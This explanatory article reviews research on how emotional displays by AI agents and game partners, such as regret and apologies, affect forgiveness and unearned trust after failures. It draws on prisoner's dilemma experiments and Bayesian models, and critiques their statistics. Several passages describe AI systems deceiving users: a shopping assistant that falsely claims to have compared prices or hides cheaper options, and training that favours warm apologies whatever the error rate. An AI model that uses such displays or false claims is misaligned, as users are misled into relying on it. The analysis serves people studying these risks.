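# Emotional Expression, Forgiveness and Unearned Trust in AI Agents

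## What forgiveness and unearned trust mean here

Emotional expression in AI agents is the display of feeling through an animated face, a tone of voice, a gesture or a choice of words. Psychologists, economists and robotics researchers study how these displays affect the people who see or hear them. Some of this research looks at how people respond after something goes wrong, such as a robot breaking a promise or a chatbot giving a false answer. Not everyone goes back to cooperating, but experiments between humans suggest that people are more likely to if they can see the other party's face. Between humans this is mostly good, because it keeps one bad turn from ruining a useful relationship. But a company designs its machine's face, and can change it without changing how often the system fails.

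### The game behind the experiments

Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Oudah and Wooders (2026), in *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas*, used a version with levers and coins to study live facial expressions between people. A player who cooperates pushes a lever that delivers three coins to the partner. A player who defects pulls it and takes one coin. Each coin works out at 20 points, which gives these payoffs:

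| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A cooperates** | 60 each | A gets 0, B gets 80 |
| **A defects** | A gets 80, B gets 0 | 20 each |

Whatever B does, A gains 20 points by defecting, scoring 80 instead of 60 if B cooperates and 20 instead of 0 if B defects. The same holds for B. So two players who each follow their own interest in a single round get 20 apiece when they could have had 60. Taking turns at exploiting each other is also worse than cooperating, because a player who earns 80 in one round and 0 in the next averages 40.

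When the same two players meet for many rounds (the iterated prisoner's dilemma), cooperating can earn more than defecting. Oudah and Wooders had each pair play at least 30 rounds, and every round after that had a 10% chance of being the last. A player who reaches round 31 can therefore expect to play ten rounds on average, including that one. Suppose the partner cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round, a strategy known as grim trigger. Cooperating throughout would earn 10 × 60 = 600 points. Defecting would earn 80 points in the first round and 20 in each of the next nine, for a total of 260.

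Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. But when both players use it and one defects by mistake, the injured player retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and they continue to alternate between scoring 80 and 0. From the first retaliation onwards, this feud is worth about 421 points to the injured player, while overlooking the mistake would restore mutual cooperation, which is worth 600. Forgiveness in this game can therefore be in a player's own interest, and slightly more generous strategies do better than tit-for-tat when players make mistakes.

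Researchers measure forgiveness by how often a player cooperates in the round immediately after the partner defects. Players who use strict tit-for-tat or grim trigger score zero, while those who always cooperate score 100%. The measure is appealing because it records a choice with money at stake. But it can't distinguish a player who has pardoned the partner from one who has done the calculation above and wants to return to payoffs of 60. It also combines cases where only the partner defected with cases where both players did, although cooperating after a mutual defection looks more like a peace offer than a pardon.

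Outside games, forgiveness means relying on a system again after it has failed, such as acting on a chatbot's next answer when its last one was wrong.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of breach

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati's study of a robot that breaks a promise, defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because you expect it to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor it. The definition comes from organisational psychology.

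Reliance is behaviour, and it can occur without trust. A student with an essay due in an hour may use a chatbot she thinks is unreliable, while a friend who thinks highly of it may have no use for it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, distinguish trust from reliance in a study of 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations, each made up of an answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of those cases and carried on in the rest. Biswas and Lin don't call carrying on trust, because the records show only what people typed. A user who looked the answer up elsewhere, found it correct and moved on would count as accepting it.

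Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is closer to reliance, since the player risks points on what the partner will do. An expressive machine might raise one measure without changing the other, so it matters which one a study used.

People's response to a breach of trust also depends on why they think it happened. A breach they attribute to inability or a mistake is a competence violation, and one they attribute to dishonesty or intent is an integrity violation. Sebo and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which participants played hiring managers and watched a taped interview with an accountant. The accountant was accused of filing a client's taxes wrongly, either through ignorance of the tax code or on purpose, and then either apologised or denied it. Participants trusted the accountant more after an apology than after a denial when the accusation was ignorance, but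 the reverse was true when the accusation was deliberate misfiling.

The usual explanation is that people weigh good and bad news differently in the two cases. A mathematician who has solved a hard problem is still seen as a good mathematician after a slip in addition, but one episode of cheating can mark a student as dishonest even if they were honest in every other exam. In the definition that Sebo and colleagues use, an apology "acknowledges both responsibility and regret", so apologizing for a mistake does little damage to trust, while apologizing for dishonesty confirms that the person was dishonest. Apologies and denials are both forms of trust repair, which means anything done after a breach to win trust back.

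Chatbots commit a familiar competence violation when they invent references. Biswas and Lin cite *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for submitting fictitious legal authorities generated by an AI system. A more everyday example is a chatbot that recommends an article that doesn't exist. An integrity violation would be a shopping assistant that tells a customer it has compared every price when it has compared none, or that withholds a cheaper option because its operator earns more on the expensive one.

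These labels describe how people read an act, and the same act can be read both ways. One user may think the chatbot that invented an article got muddled, while another may think it bluffed. Emotional expression could influence which reading they choose. An embarrassed face or a "sorry, I mixed those up" invites the kinder reading, whether or not it is true.

### When trust is unearned

Trust is unearned when it is higher than the system's conduct warrants. There is no agreed scale for how much trust a given error rate deserves, so unearned trust has to be identified by comparison. If two agents act identically and differ only in their expressions, any extra trust people place in one because of how it expresses itself is unearned.

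Two airline chatbots might each get one in ten baggage questions wrong. After an error, both give the corrected rule, but the second also shows a wincing face. If this makes customers more willing to act on the second chatbot's next answer without checking it, their extra trust is unearned, because that answer still has a one in ten chance of being wrong.

The test requires the partner's conduct to stay the same after the expression as well as before it. If a show of regret reliably comes before better behaviour, a person who responds to it is reading the partner correctly. This makes evidence from live human pairs harder to interpret. In the experiment by Oudah and Wooders, players who could see their partner's expressions forgave more, but their partners also cooperated more, so the extra forgiveness may have been well placed. A computer player that follows one fixed script whatever expression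 it shows rules out this possibility, so scripted agents are much better suited to the test.

The comparison also measures the difference in trust between the two chatbots, not whether people trust either one too much or too little. People may abandon the plain chatbot after a single error, even though it is right nine times in ten. A wincing face might then bring their reliance closer to what the chatbot's accuracy justifies. The extra trust would still be unearned in the sense used here, but it would do little harm. The same wince would be harmful if the chatbot were wrong half the time.

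In 2021, before the current products existed, more than 20 DeepMind scientists warned that when a system seems human, users credit it with real empathy and rational thought, and so trust it without good reason. This account comes from InternetUA's *Live Avatar від Google* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on an animated face that Google now sells.

### Machines that show emotion in 2026

That face belongs to Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar, which Google announced on 24 September (Chang and Zheng, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*). It combines a speech model with video generated during the conversation. *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars* (McNeal, 2026) describes a customer service tool for businesses, whose lip movements and facial expressions adapt as it switches between 97 languages. It can check a guest into a hotel while the guest keeps talking.

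On 9 November, the Seattle company Nuance Labs released Emma, an AI persona with a more elaborate face. According to *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026), an actress supplied the face and voice, and the designers modelled joy, sadness and anger on one particular character because averaging many faces gives a muted result. Emma spread widely on social media, Skinner reported for Newsweek in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*. In the company's headline measurement, which used 1,785 questions from recorded conversations, the timing of its system's replies overlapped with that of the original human speaker 89% of the time, against 35% for the nearest competitor. This measures how natural a conversation feels and has no bearing on whether Emma's answers are right.

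Voice reaches far more people. Gizchina's *ChatGPT’s ‘smartest voice model ever’ is rolling out to everyone* (2026) reports that 150 million people use ChatGPT Voice each week. In July, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's older voice mode with a model called GPT-Live. Bonifacic's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (2026) notes that the new model listens and speaks at the same time, so it can acknowledge users while they are still talking. Outside developers have been able to build on it with custom voices since September, when OpenAI published *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

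Some systems also detect emotion, which is a separate ability from showing it. eWeek's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* describes a Google voice model that picks up frustration or confusion from a speaker's tone and pace. A designer could combine the two abilities so that a system replies sympathetically just when a failure has annoyed someone.

Robots are a smaller market so far. The Chinese firm UBTech unveiled its U1 companion robots in the summer. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *China’s UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots* that they are meant for people's homes, where they would learn users' routines and recognise their emotions. The company has suggested it could make custom versions with the face and voice of a real person.

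Plain text can carry emotion too, so any chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry about that" is an expressive agent here. China now regulates emotional AI services that use text. Interim measures that five government agencies issued jointly took effect on 15 July, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating while offering care or companionship, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that they apply to text, images, audio and video. Work assistants are exempt, so an office chatbot that apologises warmly for losing a file seems to fall outside the rules.

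### Three separate questions

Three things determine whether an expressive machine can keep trust that its conduct doesn't justify, and the evidence for them differs in kind and quality.

To test whether expression restores cooperation at all, researchers need to compare people who have suffered the same sort of defection but differ in whether they can see their partner's expressions. Oudah and Wooders found more forgiveness among human pairs who could see them.

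Emotional expressions may affect people differently when they know that their partner is a machine. A person's wince may betray guilt, but a machine's wince reflects a choice by its designers, so anyone who keeps that in mind has a reason to ignore it. This matters in practice because disclosure is becoming normal. Nuance Labs promises that Emma will never claim to be human, and IAPP gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the EU's AI Act would oblige chatbot and companion providers to disclose that their products are not human. Findings from people who believed they were dealing with a human may not carry over to such products, so some experiments with scripted computer players vary whether participants believe their partner is human.

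The standard measure of forgiveness covers only the next round, so it doesn't show whether the effect of emotional expression lasts when an agent's conduct does not improve. A second chance does little harm if the partner then behaves well. The harder case is an agent that fails, shows regret and fails again in the same way. If people stop responding to the regret after the second or third time, expression does little more than make them lenient about early mistakes. If they keep responding, the agent can keep failing while they bear the consequences. Finding out which happens would require repeated failures by the same agent, preferably over weeks of use, and the game that Oudah and Wooders ran lasted 10 to 15 minutes.

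## Why a display of regret could change what people do

A show of regret after a defection doesn't restore the points the injured player lost in that round. The leading theory is that if regret changes what the player does next, it does so by changing what they expect from the partner in later rounds.

### Working back from a face to a goal

According to appraisal theories of emotion, what people feel depends on how they judge events against their goals. They feel joy when an outcome suits their goals and sadness when it doesn't. If they blame someone else for a bad outcome, they feel anger, and if they blame themselves, they feel regret.

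An observer who knows what happened and how the partner reacted can infer what the partner wanted, which psychologists call reverse appraisal. A smile after both players cooperate suggests that the partner wanted cooperation, but the same smile after the partner has taken 80 points and left the other player with nothing suggests that the partner wanted to exploit them. Regret after exploitation suggests that the partner would rather have cooperated, while regret after mutual cooperation suggests that the partner is sorry to have missed a chance to exploit the other player.

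de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, in *Reading People’s Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, tested this with 40 people, who each played 25 rounds against a computer player with an animated face. The computer always opened with a defection and then played tit-for-tat, and it always used the same two expressions. Only their timing differed. People cooperated in 44.6% of rounds when the face showed joy at mutual cooperation and regret at exploiting them, and in 23.8% when it showed the reverse. So a smile doesn't simply make people friendlier. The experiment had no expressionless player, though, so it can't show how much of the gap came from one pattern encouraging people and how much from the other putting them off.

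In a larger online experiment, 926 people imagined a single round and rated from 1 to 7 how likely the partner was to cooperate next. When the partner exploited them and showed no reaction, the average rating was 3.21. A regretful face raised it to 4.63, and the typed sentence "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it" raised it to 5.02. Joy after exploitation made no detectable difference, perhaps because it added nothing to what people had already inferred from the defection.

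A rival explanation is emotional contagion, in which people mimic the faces they see and catch the feelings behind them. The typed sentence matters because it gives them no face to mimic. de Melo and colleagues think both processes may operate, but they found that regret affected players' next choices largely by changing how much players thought the partner blamed itself. (The researchers asked about blame just before each choice, which may have prompted some of this reasoning.) *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions* reports that, in the same kind of game, the partner's expressions strongly affected how players said they felt, while the partner's past choices strongly affected what players did. If expressions changed behaviour mainly through feelings, players' feelings and choices should have moved together more closely.

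### One defection, with and without regret

A consistent observer should use Bayes' rule to work out how much to change their mind. Suppose a player thinks their partner has a 60% chance of being a cooperative type, who defects in 10% of rounds, and a 40% chance of being an exploiter, who defects in 70%. Out of 100 such partners, 6 of the 60 cooperative ones and 28 of the 40 exploiters would defect in a given round. After one defection, the chance that the partner is cooperative falls to 6 in 34, or about 18%.

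Now suppose that cooperative types show regret after 80% of their defections and exploiters after 20%. On average, 4.8 of the 6 cooperative defectors and 5.6 of the 28 exploiters will look regretful. Seeing regret then raises the belief that a defector is cooperative from 18% to 4.8 in 10.4, or about 46%. But if exploiters also show regret after 80% of their defections, 22.4 of them will look regretful, and the belief stays at 18%.

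Whenever a display of regret is informative, its absence is too. With the 80% and 20% figures, a partner who defects and shows no regret has only a 5% chance of being cooperative.

The effect of repeated defections is easier to follow using odds. The player starts with odds of 3 to 2 that the partner is cooperative. A defection divides the odds by 7 and a show of regret multiplies them by 4, so each defection with a show of regret multiplies them by 4/7.

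| Defections in a row | Face hidden | Regret shown every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 18% | 46% |
| 2 | 3% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 22% |

Showing regret slows the fall in belief but doesn't stop it. Still, a partner who has defected three times and shown regret each time is in better standing than one who has defected once with a hidden face.

The effect is more troubling when a partner sometimes cooperates, as most do. In this example, each act of cooperation triples the odds that the partner is cooperative, since cooperative types cooperate in 90% of rounds and exploiters in 30%. If the partner alternates between cooperating and defecting with regret, the odds are multiplied by 3 × 4/7, or about 1.7, every two rounds. The player grows more confident that the partner is cooperative, even though it defects half the time. If the partner's face were hidden, the same conduct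 would multiply the odds by 3/7, and the player would quickly lose that confidence. Over a long game, the player keeps believing in a partner who always shows regret until it defects in about 66% of rounds, compared with 36% for a partner whose face is hidden.

The player in this example calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that exploiters rarely show regret. A player who tracked how often regret preceded another defection would revise that assumption, and the extra trust would fade.

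People's stated beliefs about a partner change a lot when it shows regret. In *Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision-Making*, de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues fitted a model to 940 judgements about imagined partners. After the partner had exploited them, people put the probability that it would cooperate next at 67% if it showed guilt, 25% if its face was neutral and 18% if it showed joy.

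People's choices change much less. *A Computer Model of the Interpersonal Effect of Emotion*, by de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, pooled 12,432 rounds from three studies in which people played against computer players. After the computer player exploited them, people cooperated in the next round 36% of the time if its face showed shame and 26% if it showed joy or no emotion. Even that gap is uncertain, because the shame figure comes from only one of the studies. Adding expressions to a model that already used the round's outcome reduced its error rate in predicting new choices only from 38.2% to 38.0%.

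### When forgiving pays

A change of belief affects what a calculating player does only if it moves them past the threshold where forgiving becomes worthwhile. In the game Oudah and Wooders used, that threshold is surprisingly low.

Suppose two players have fallen into mutual defection and are earning 20 points each. One of them considers cooperating for a round to see whether the partner follows. That costs 20 points, whatever the partner does in that round. If the partner then resumes cooperation, each later round is worth 60 points instead of 20, a gain of 40. Once the game has passed round 30, players can expect nine further rounds on average, so a successful attempt gains 9 × 40 = 360 points. If *p* is the chance that the partner resumes cooperation, trying pays when

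360*p* > 20, or *p* > 5.6%.

Earlier in the game, with more rounds to come, the threshold is lower still.

The chance that the partner is a cooperative type is a rough guide to the chance that it will resume cooperation. After one defection with a hidden face, that chance is still 18%, three times the threshold. A calculating player should therefore forgive without seeing any regret, and a display of regret would not change its decision. The chance falls below the threshold, to 5%, only after an unregretful defection.

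Regret changes the decision only near the end of the game, when two rounds are left. With *n* rounds left, the threshold for giving a partner another chance is 1/(2*n*). For two rounds that is 25%, which the regretful partner meets at 46% and the hidden partner misses at 18%. With one round left the threshold is 50%, too high for either partner, and with three it is about 17%, low enough for both.

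People forgive much less than they would if they followed this arithmetic. In the pooled games, players defected 64% of the time even after a display of shame, although those games offered a smaller gain from cooperation. Players may be more pessimistic than the example assumes, want to punish the partner, or hate being exploited twice. Many of them seem to need more persuading than the points alone would require, so a regretful face could change their decision.

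The threshold for relying on a chatbot can be much higher. Suppose accepting an answer unchecked saves two minutes if it is right and loses three hours if it is wrong. Skipping the check is then worthwhile only if the answer has about a 99% chance of being right. A regretful face that changes someone's belief only slightly could still do a lot of harm if it leads them to skip the check.

### What keeps regret honest

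The jump from 18% to 46% depends on exploiters seldom showing regret, yet they have an incentive to show it if it wins them another chance. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that takes no effort or money to send and doesn't commit the sender to anything. An honest signal is one that dishonest senders find too difficult or too expensive to copy.

Spontaneous facial expressions might be credible signals of regret because they are hard to fake. Oudah and Wooders describe a sad face after a defection as a "socially costly apology-signal", but their players paid nothing to look sad. Any credibility probably came from the fact that software read each player's face live, so players could not pick an expression from a menu. But people can pose, and lie-detection research has found that observers are poor at spotting cheats from their faces, especially strangers' faces.

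An apology is harder to fake when it comes with money. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2019) sets out a theory of a customer who can't tell whether a bad experience came from a bad firm or from bad luck, then tests it on Uber riders. Suppose a reliable firm expects to earn $20 more from a customer who stays, while an unreliable firm expects only $4 because its customers soon discover that it's unreliable. An apology with a $5 voucher makes the customer 40 percentage points more likely to stay. That increase is worth $8 to the reliable firm but only $1.60 to the unreliable one, so only the reliable firm gains by spending the $5, and customers are right to take the voucher as a sign of reliability. If the apology is free, both firms send it, so the customer can't use it to tell them apart.

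Halperin and colleagues expect apologies to separate good firms from bad if the two differ in future earnings, if apologizing costs good firms less, or if the two fail in different circumstances. In their theory, apologies work best early on, while the customer is still unsure about the firm, and become less effective as the customer gains experience with it. An apology can even backfire if it implies a promise to do better, because a firm that fails again has then broken its word as well as delivered bad service.

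A whole population can run into the same problem. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity under emotion expression*, Correia da Fonseca, de Melo and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 players who carried reputations from one partner to the next and copied the habits of more successful players. Under the basic rule, any defection earned a bad reputation. Under an alternative rule, a player with a good reputation could defect and keep it by showing regret. Players sometimes made mistakes, and the alternative rule kept a good player from losing their reputation over a single one. Cooperation therefore rose as observers used that rule more often. But when they used it every time, cooperation collapsed, because players who always defected and always showed regret kept their good reputations.

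None of the observers in these simulations could detect feigned regret. Defectors who feigned it suffered only because some observers ignored faces and judged by conduct. *Do Emotional Expressions Impact Cooperation?* (Gratch, 2025), an essay on the simulations by one of the researchers, describes these defectors as "identified and punished over time", which overstates the observers' ability. Gratch's argument that expressions stay credible only if deceivers lose more than they gain is stronger.

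### A model of 711 players

The two-type example simplifies the arithmetic, but people presumably see a partner's selfishness as a matter of degree. In *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions*, Terada, de Melo and colleagues built a model on that basis and compared it with the judgements of 711 people. The data came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations* (de Melo, Terada and Santos, 2021). Each person played 20 rounds against a scripted computer player whose initial reputation, strategy and expressions varied.

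The model describes a partner by an angle θ, which sets how much weight the partner gives to each player's payoff:

value of an outcome = cos θ × partner's own payoff + sin θ × other player's payoff.

At 0° the partner cares only about their own payoff, and at 45° they weigh both equally. With the payoffs used by Oudah and Wooders, a partner at 0° values exploitation at 80 and mutual cooperation at 60. A partner at 45° values them at about 57 and 85. The model assumes that partners tend to choose what they value, show joy when they get it and show regret when they don't. After each round it updates the belief about θ:

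new belief ∝ P(choice | θ)^α × P(expression | θ, outcome)^β × (old belief)^γ.

This is Bayes' rule with three added exponents, which control how much actions, expressions and earlier beliefs count. Terada and colleagues set all three to 1. They based the starting belief on the partner's reputation, using 0° for a bad reputation, 22.5° for an unknown one and 45° for a good one.

In one player's game, the partner started with a bad reputation, and the model's estimate was centred on 0°. Two rounds of mutual cooperation with joy moved the estimate towards 45°. The player then exploited the partner, who showed anger, and the estimate moved part of the way back. In the fourth round the partner exploited the player and showed regret, and the estimate moved towards 45° again. Under the model's assumptions, regret can outweigh the defection it follows. The effect is weaker in the two-type example,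 where a regretful defection still lowers belief. By the last round the estimate was 41°, with a 69% chance of cooperation.

Across all players, the model's estimates correlated at 0.36 with people's final ratings of the partner's reputation and at 0.42 with how much cooperation they expected in the last round. The estimates therefore explained about 13% and 18% of the variation in those answers. Terada and colleagues assumed that everyone makes the same inference, although some people may pay more attention to actions than to faces. They also derived the links between θ and expressions from theory without checking them against real expressions.

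A larger problem is that the correlations may have little to do with faces. In the 2021 experiment, the partner's strategy explained ten to twelve times as much of the variation in cooperation and final reputation as its expressions did, and Terada and colleagues note that the answers cluster by strategy. They report no version of the model without expressions, so a model that used only actions might have fitted about as well. The older model of imagined partners was compared with a version without expressions. Expressions improved its predictions, but adding people's judgements about goals and blame, the central step in reverse appraisal, gave no clear further improvement. That test also favoured faces, because people imagined only one round and had no past actions to consider.

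An agent's actions may sometimes cancel out the effect of the emotions it expresses. In *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, de Melo and Terada (2020) found that expressions changed how people responded to generous computer players but not to extortionate ones.

### When a designer chooses the regret

A designer can give the same display of regret to a system that fails once in a hundred answers and to one that fails in half of them. Regret is then as common in bad systems as in good ones, and a user who knows this should keep their estimate at 18% after a failure. A user who interprets the machine's regret as they would a person's arrives at 46%. The 28-percentage-point difference in this example is unearned trust.

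The theory also predicts that showing regret most helps systems that fail between about 36% and 66% of the time. If users keep interpreting regret this way, these systems would keep trust that they would otherwise lose. More reliable systems would regain trust without showing regret, only more slowly, and less reliable ones would eventually lose it even if they showed regret. Changing the invented numbers above would change these percentages but not the pattern.

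A designer could make regret informative without making it costly. For example, a chatbot could express regret only after a separate check had confirmed the error and corrected the answer. Users who knew about the check could then learn from the display that the next answer had been corrected. A refund could also work, for the same reason as the voucher.

If a developer rewards a chatbot for pleasing or retaining users, and users forgive more readily after a warm apology, training will favour warm apologies whether or not the error rate falls. These apologies can deceive users even if nobody intended them to.

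The two explanations of how facial expressions affect people make different predictions about users who know that a designer chose the agent's expression. If people infer goals from the expression, this knowledge should weaken the effect. If they mainly catch the emotion a face shows, the knowledge should matter much less.

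## Live facial expressions between two people

Games between two people are a poor test of unearned trust, but they can show whether seeing a partner's face makes people more forgiving. Oudah and Wooders tested this most directly and found that it does, although their headline figure makes the effect look larger and more certain than it is.

### Drawn faces on a screen

The players were 172 students at New York University Abu Dhabi. Each sat in a private cubicle and kept the same partner throughout. A webcam filmed every player, and software scored the player's face from 0 to 100 for neutrality and seven emotions. In the group of 86 who could see their partner's expressions, each player's screen showed a simple drawn face, or avatar, with whichever of the partner's emotions scored highest. If no emotion scored above 60, the avatar looked neutral, and if the software lost track of the face,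 the avatar disappeared. The other 86, the control group, played the same game with an empty space in place of the avatar.

The avatars hid the players' gender, race and looks, which might otherwise have affected how they treated each other. Another 113 students checked that the avatars were easy to read. They identified joy 99% of the time and every other expression more than 80% of the time, except contempt, which they identified 57% of the time. None of the avatars showed guilt or regret, so sadness was the closest expression available to a player who felt sorry.

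### A small push in every round

Players who could see avatars cooperated more. In the main regression, the coefficient for avatars is 0.47 in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting). That means a typical player would cooperate in about 76% of rounds with avatars and 67% without them.

Oudah and Wooders found that players with avatars were more likely than those without to cooperate after they or their partner had defected. They found no significant difference between the two groups after either player had cooperated.

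They also fitted a model that includes what both players did in the previous round. A partner's cooperation adds 2.76 to the log-odds of cooperating, and the player's own cooperation adds 1.69. The avatars add only 0.19. For a typical player, these figures work out as follows:

| Previous round | Chance of cooperating, no avatars | Chance of cooperating, avatars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 92% | 93% |
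| Only the player defected | 68% | 72% |
| Only the partner defected | 42% | 47% |
| Both defected | 12% | 14% |

The partner's behavior affects whether a player cooperates far more than seeing an avatar does. When players can't see avatars, those who cooperated are 50 percentage points less likely to cooperate again if their partner defected than if their partner cooperated. Seeing avatars reduces this drop by about five points.

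Small effects can add up over 30 rounds, though, because each act of cooperation makes the next one more likely. If two typical players followed the percentages in the table through a long game, they would cooperate in about 64% of rounds without avatars and 74% with them, a gap close to the one in the main regression. So being slightly more willing to cooperate in every round would be enough to produce the whole result.

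It also means that faces need not have a special effect after a defection. This model adds the same 0.19 after every outcome, and the effect is larger in percentage terms after a partner's defection only because players who have just cooperated together already cooperate 92% of the time. Oudah and Wooders describe facial expressions as a "circuit breaker" that matters when cooperation breaks down. To support that, they would need to show that avatars had a larger effect after defection than after cooperation, but they report only that the difference was significant in one case and not in the other.

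After the game, players rated their partner on eight measures, including likability, intelligence and trustworthiness. The only significant difference reported was that players with avatars thought their partner more forgiving. With eight ratings, the chance of finding at least one such difference by luck is roughly one in three. There is no sign that seeing a partner's expressions made the partner seem more trustworthy.

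### Little sign of remorse

Oudah and Wooders's data offer little support for their view that players forgave because they could see that a defector felt bad about it. When they added facial readings for both players to the model with past actions, the effect of the avatars fell to 0.14 and was no longer significant. None of the partner's emotions significantly predicted cooperation either. Sadness, the closest of these emotions to remorse, had a coefficient of 0.84 with a standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of 0.83. This estimate is in the right direction but far too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

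I wouldn't count this as strong evidence against remorse, because the model isn't well suited to finding it.

The model uses readings from before each choice and leaves out the period after the previous choice, when players react to the result. It's also unclear whether the readings match what the partner saw. The main text describes them as displayed expressions, but the supplement describes them as raw scores, which would include expressions too faint to change the avatar.

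Faint expressions are a problem for the remorse explanation more generally. Players with avatars showed less joy and more negative emotion after defecting, but Oudah and Wooders accept that some of these reactions may have been too subtle for the avatar to display. They don't report how often a sad avatar followed a defection. In the supplement they name joy as the main signal behind the return to cooperation, and joy after defecting doesn't suggest remorse.

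The avatars might have affected cooperation in ways that didn't depend on their expressions. Players who could see their partner also knew that their partner could see them, and feeling watched could explain why they returned to cooperation after their own defection. Seeing an avatar may also have reminded players that they were dealing with a person. The control condition showed an empty space instead of an avatar, so it can't rule that out. A better control would show an avatar with a fixed neutral expression, or one with expressions recorded from a different pair.

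### Problems with the comparison

Looking only at rounds that follow a defection introduces a bias, because the avatars also affected when players defected. Oudah and Wooders describe players without avatars as trapped in cycles of mutual defection. A partner's defection in that group was therefore more likely to be part of such a cycle, during which people rarely cooperate.

Based on the percentages in the table, a player in the long game between two typical players cooperates after the partner's defection 23% of the time without avatars and 29% with them. Without avatars, the player also defects in 64% of the rounds in which the partner defects, compared with 55% with avatars. This difference in the mix of rounds would produce a gap of about three points, nearly half the total, even if avatars had no effect on how players responded to any particular outcome.

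The avatar sessions ran in May and June 2023 and the control sessions in November, so any difference between the students who signed up in those months could have contributed to the result. The avatar group was 60% male and the control group 52%.

The statistics have a more serious problem. Oudah and Wooders list 86 players in their regression tables, although 172 took part. The 0.47 coefficient has a standard error of 0.07, which is about what the model would produce if the same 86 people had played in both conditions, but no student played in both. Most likely, both groups used the same player numbers, and the software treated two students with the same number as one person.

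Based on the variation between players in the published table, the standard error should be at least 0.22. This estimate treats each player's choices as independent of their partner's, which they clearly aren't. If partners always behaved alike, each condition would effectively have only 43 independent observations, one per pair, and the standard error would be about 0.31. An effect of 0.47 would be just significant by the usual test with a standard error of 0.22, but not with one of 0.31. These calculations are rough, and a reanalysis of the raw data could settle the matter. Until then, the result suggests that visible expressions might help but doesn't establish that they do.

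### Across a table and over video

In *The Interplay Between Face-to-Face Contact and Feedback on Cooperation*, Behrens and Kret (2019) avoided some of these problems by having every pair play both with and without seeing each other. Two students sat at a table. For half of the experiment, they looked at each other for four seconds before each choice, and for the other half, a screen blocked their view. Across the 57 pairs analyzed, players cooperated 64% of the time when they could see each other and 62% when they couldn't.

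That difference is tiny, but it was larger when players had a defection to forgive. Seeing the partner's face multiplied the odds of cooperating by 1.54 after players heard that the partner had defected, but made no detectable difference after they heard that the partner had cooperated. Behrens and Kret also tested whether the effect of faces differed between these two cases, and it did. This is better evidence than anything in the avatar experiment that faces have a special effect after defection.

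Even if seeing a partner's face made players more forgiving, this isn't evidence that they were responding to remorse. A third of the pairs received reports about their partner's choices that, without their knowledge, were wrong half the time. A partner reported as defecting might therefore have cooperated and had nothing to look sorry about. If seeing faces made these players more forgiving too, remorse is unlikely to be the reason. Behrens and Kret pooled them with pairs who received accurate reports, so the published result doesn't show whether it did. They suggest that face-to-face contact may strengthen the norm of cooperating, and say they can't tell which facial cue, if any, mattered. The effect of seeing faces also depended on whether pairs began with the screen up or down.

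Shore, Robertson and colleagues (2023), in *Facial Regulation During Dyadic Interaction*, looked for a direct link between one player's face and the other's next choice. Pairs played ten rounds over silent live video, choosing whether to "split" or "steal" lottery tickets. After a partner stole, a player's odds of stealing in the next round were 2.6 times as high. After accounting for past choices, the researchers found no detectable effect of how positive the partner looked just after the result, whether software or the players themselves judged the expression. Smiles had no detectable effect either.

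However, these tests averaged over all outcomes. A smile after mutual cooperation and a smile after stealing should have opposite effects on the other player, and these could have cancelled out.

Shore and colleagues found that players cooperated more when they thought their partner was playing up positive emotion, or at least holding it back less. The researchers had expected players to be wary of partners who seemed to be managing their expressions. A rating ten points above a player's usual level, on a 100-point scale, went with about 24% lower odds of defecting. Players gave these ratings after the game, while watching clips of it, so their memories of what happened next may have influenced them. If the finding holds up, people can notice that a display is deliberate and still respond to it, which matters for machines with designed expressions.

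Han, Hoegen and colleagues (2025), in *How Expression, Context and Perspective Determine Judgments of Emotion*, used 907 clips from the same games to compare what players said they felt with what their partners thought they felt. The two correlated at only 0.40. Partners took a smile as a sign of happiness after mutual cooperation, or when the smiling player had just exploited them, but ignored it when they had just exploited the smiling player. This fits the theory that people interpret expressions in light of what has happened, though the low correlation shows that they often misread them. There was also little remorse to detect, since players who had exploited their partner reported positive feelings on average, though less positive than after mutual cooperation.

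### When smiling goes with exploitation

Looking friendly can also be a disadvantage. In *Emotional Signaling in a Social Dilemma*, Stratou, Hoegen and colleagues studied 93 pairs in Los Angeles who played a similar game over video. Partners were more likely to abandon mutual cooperation and exploit players who showed more positive emotion. One explanation is that smiling makes a player look easy to exploit. Negative expressions didn't clearly protect players, and pairs earned less in total when one of them showed more negative emotion.

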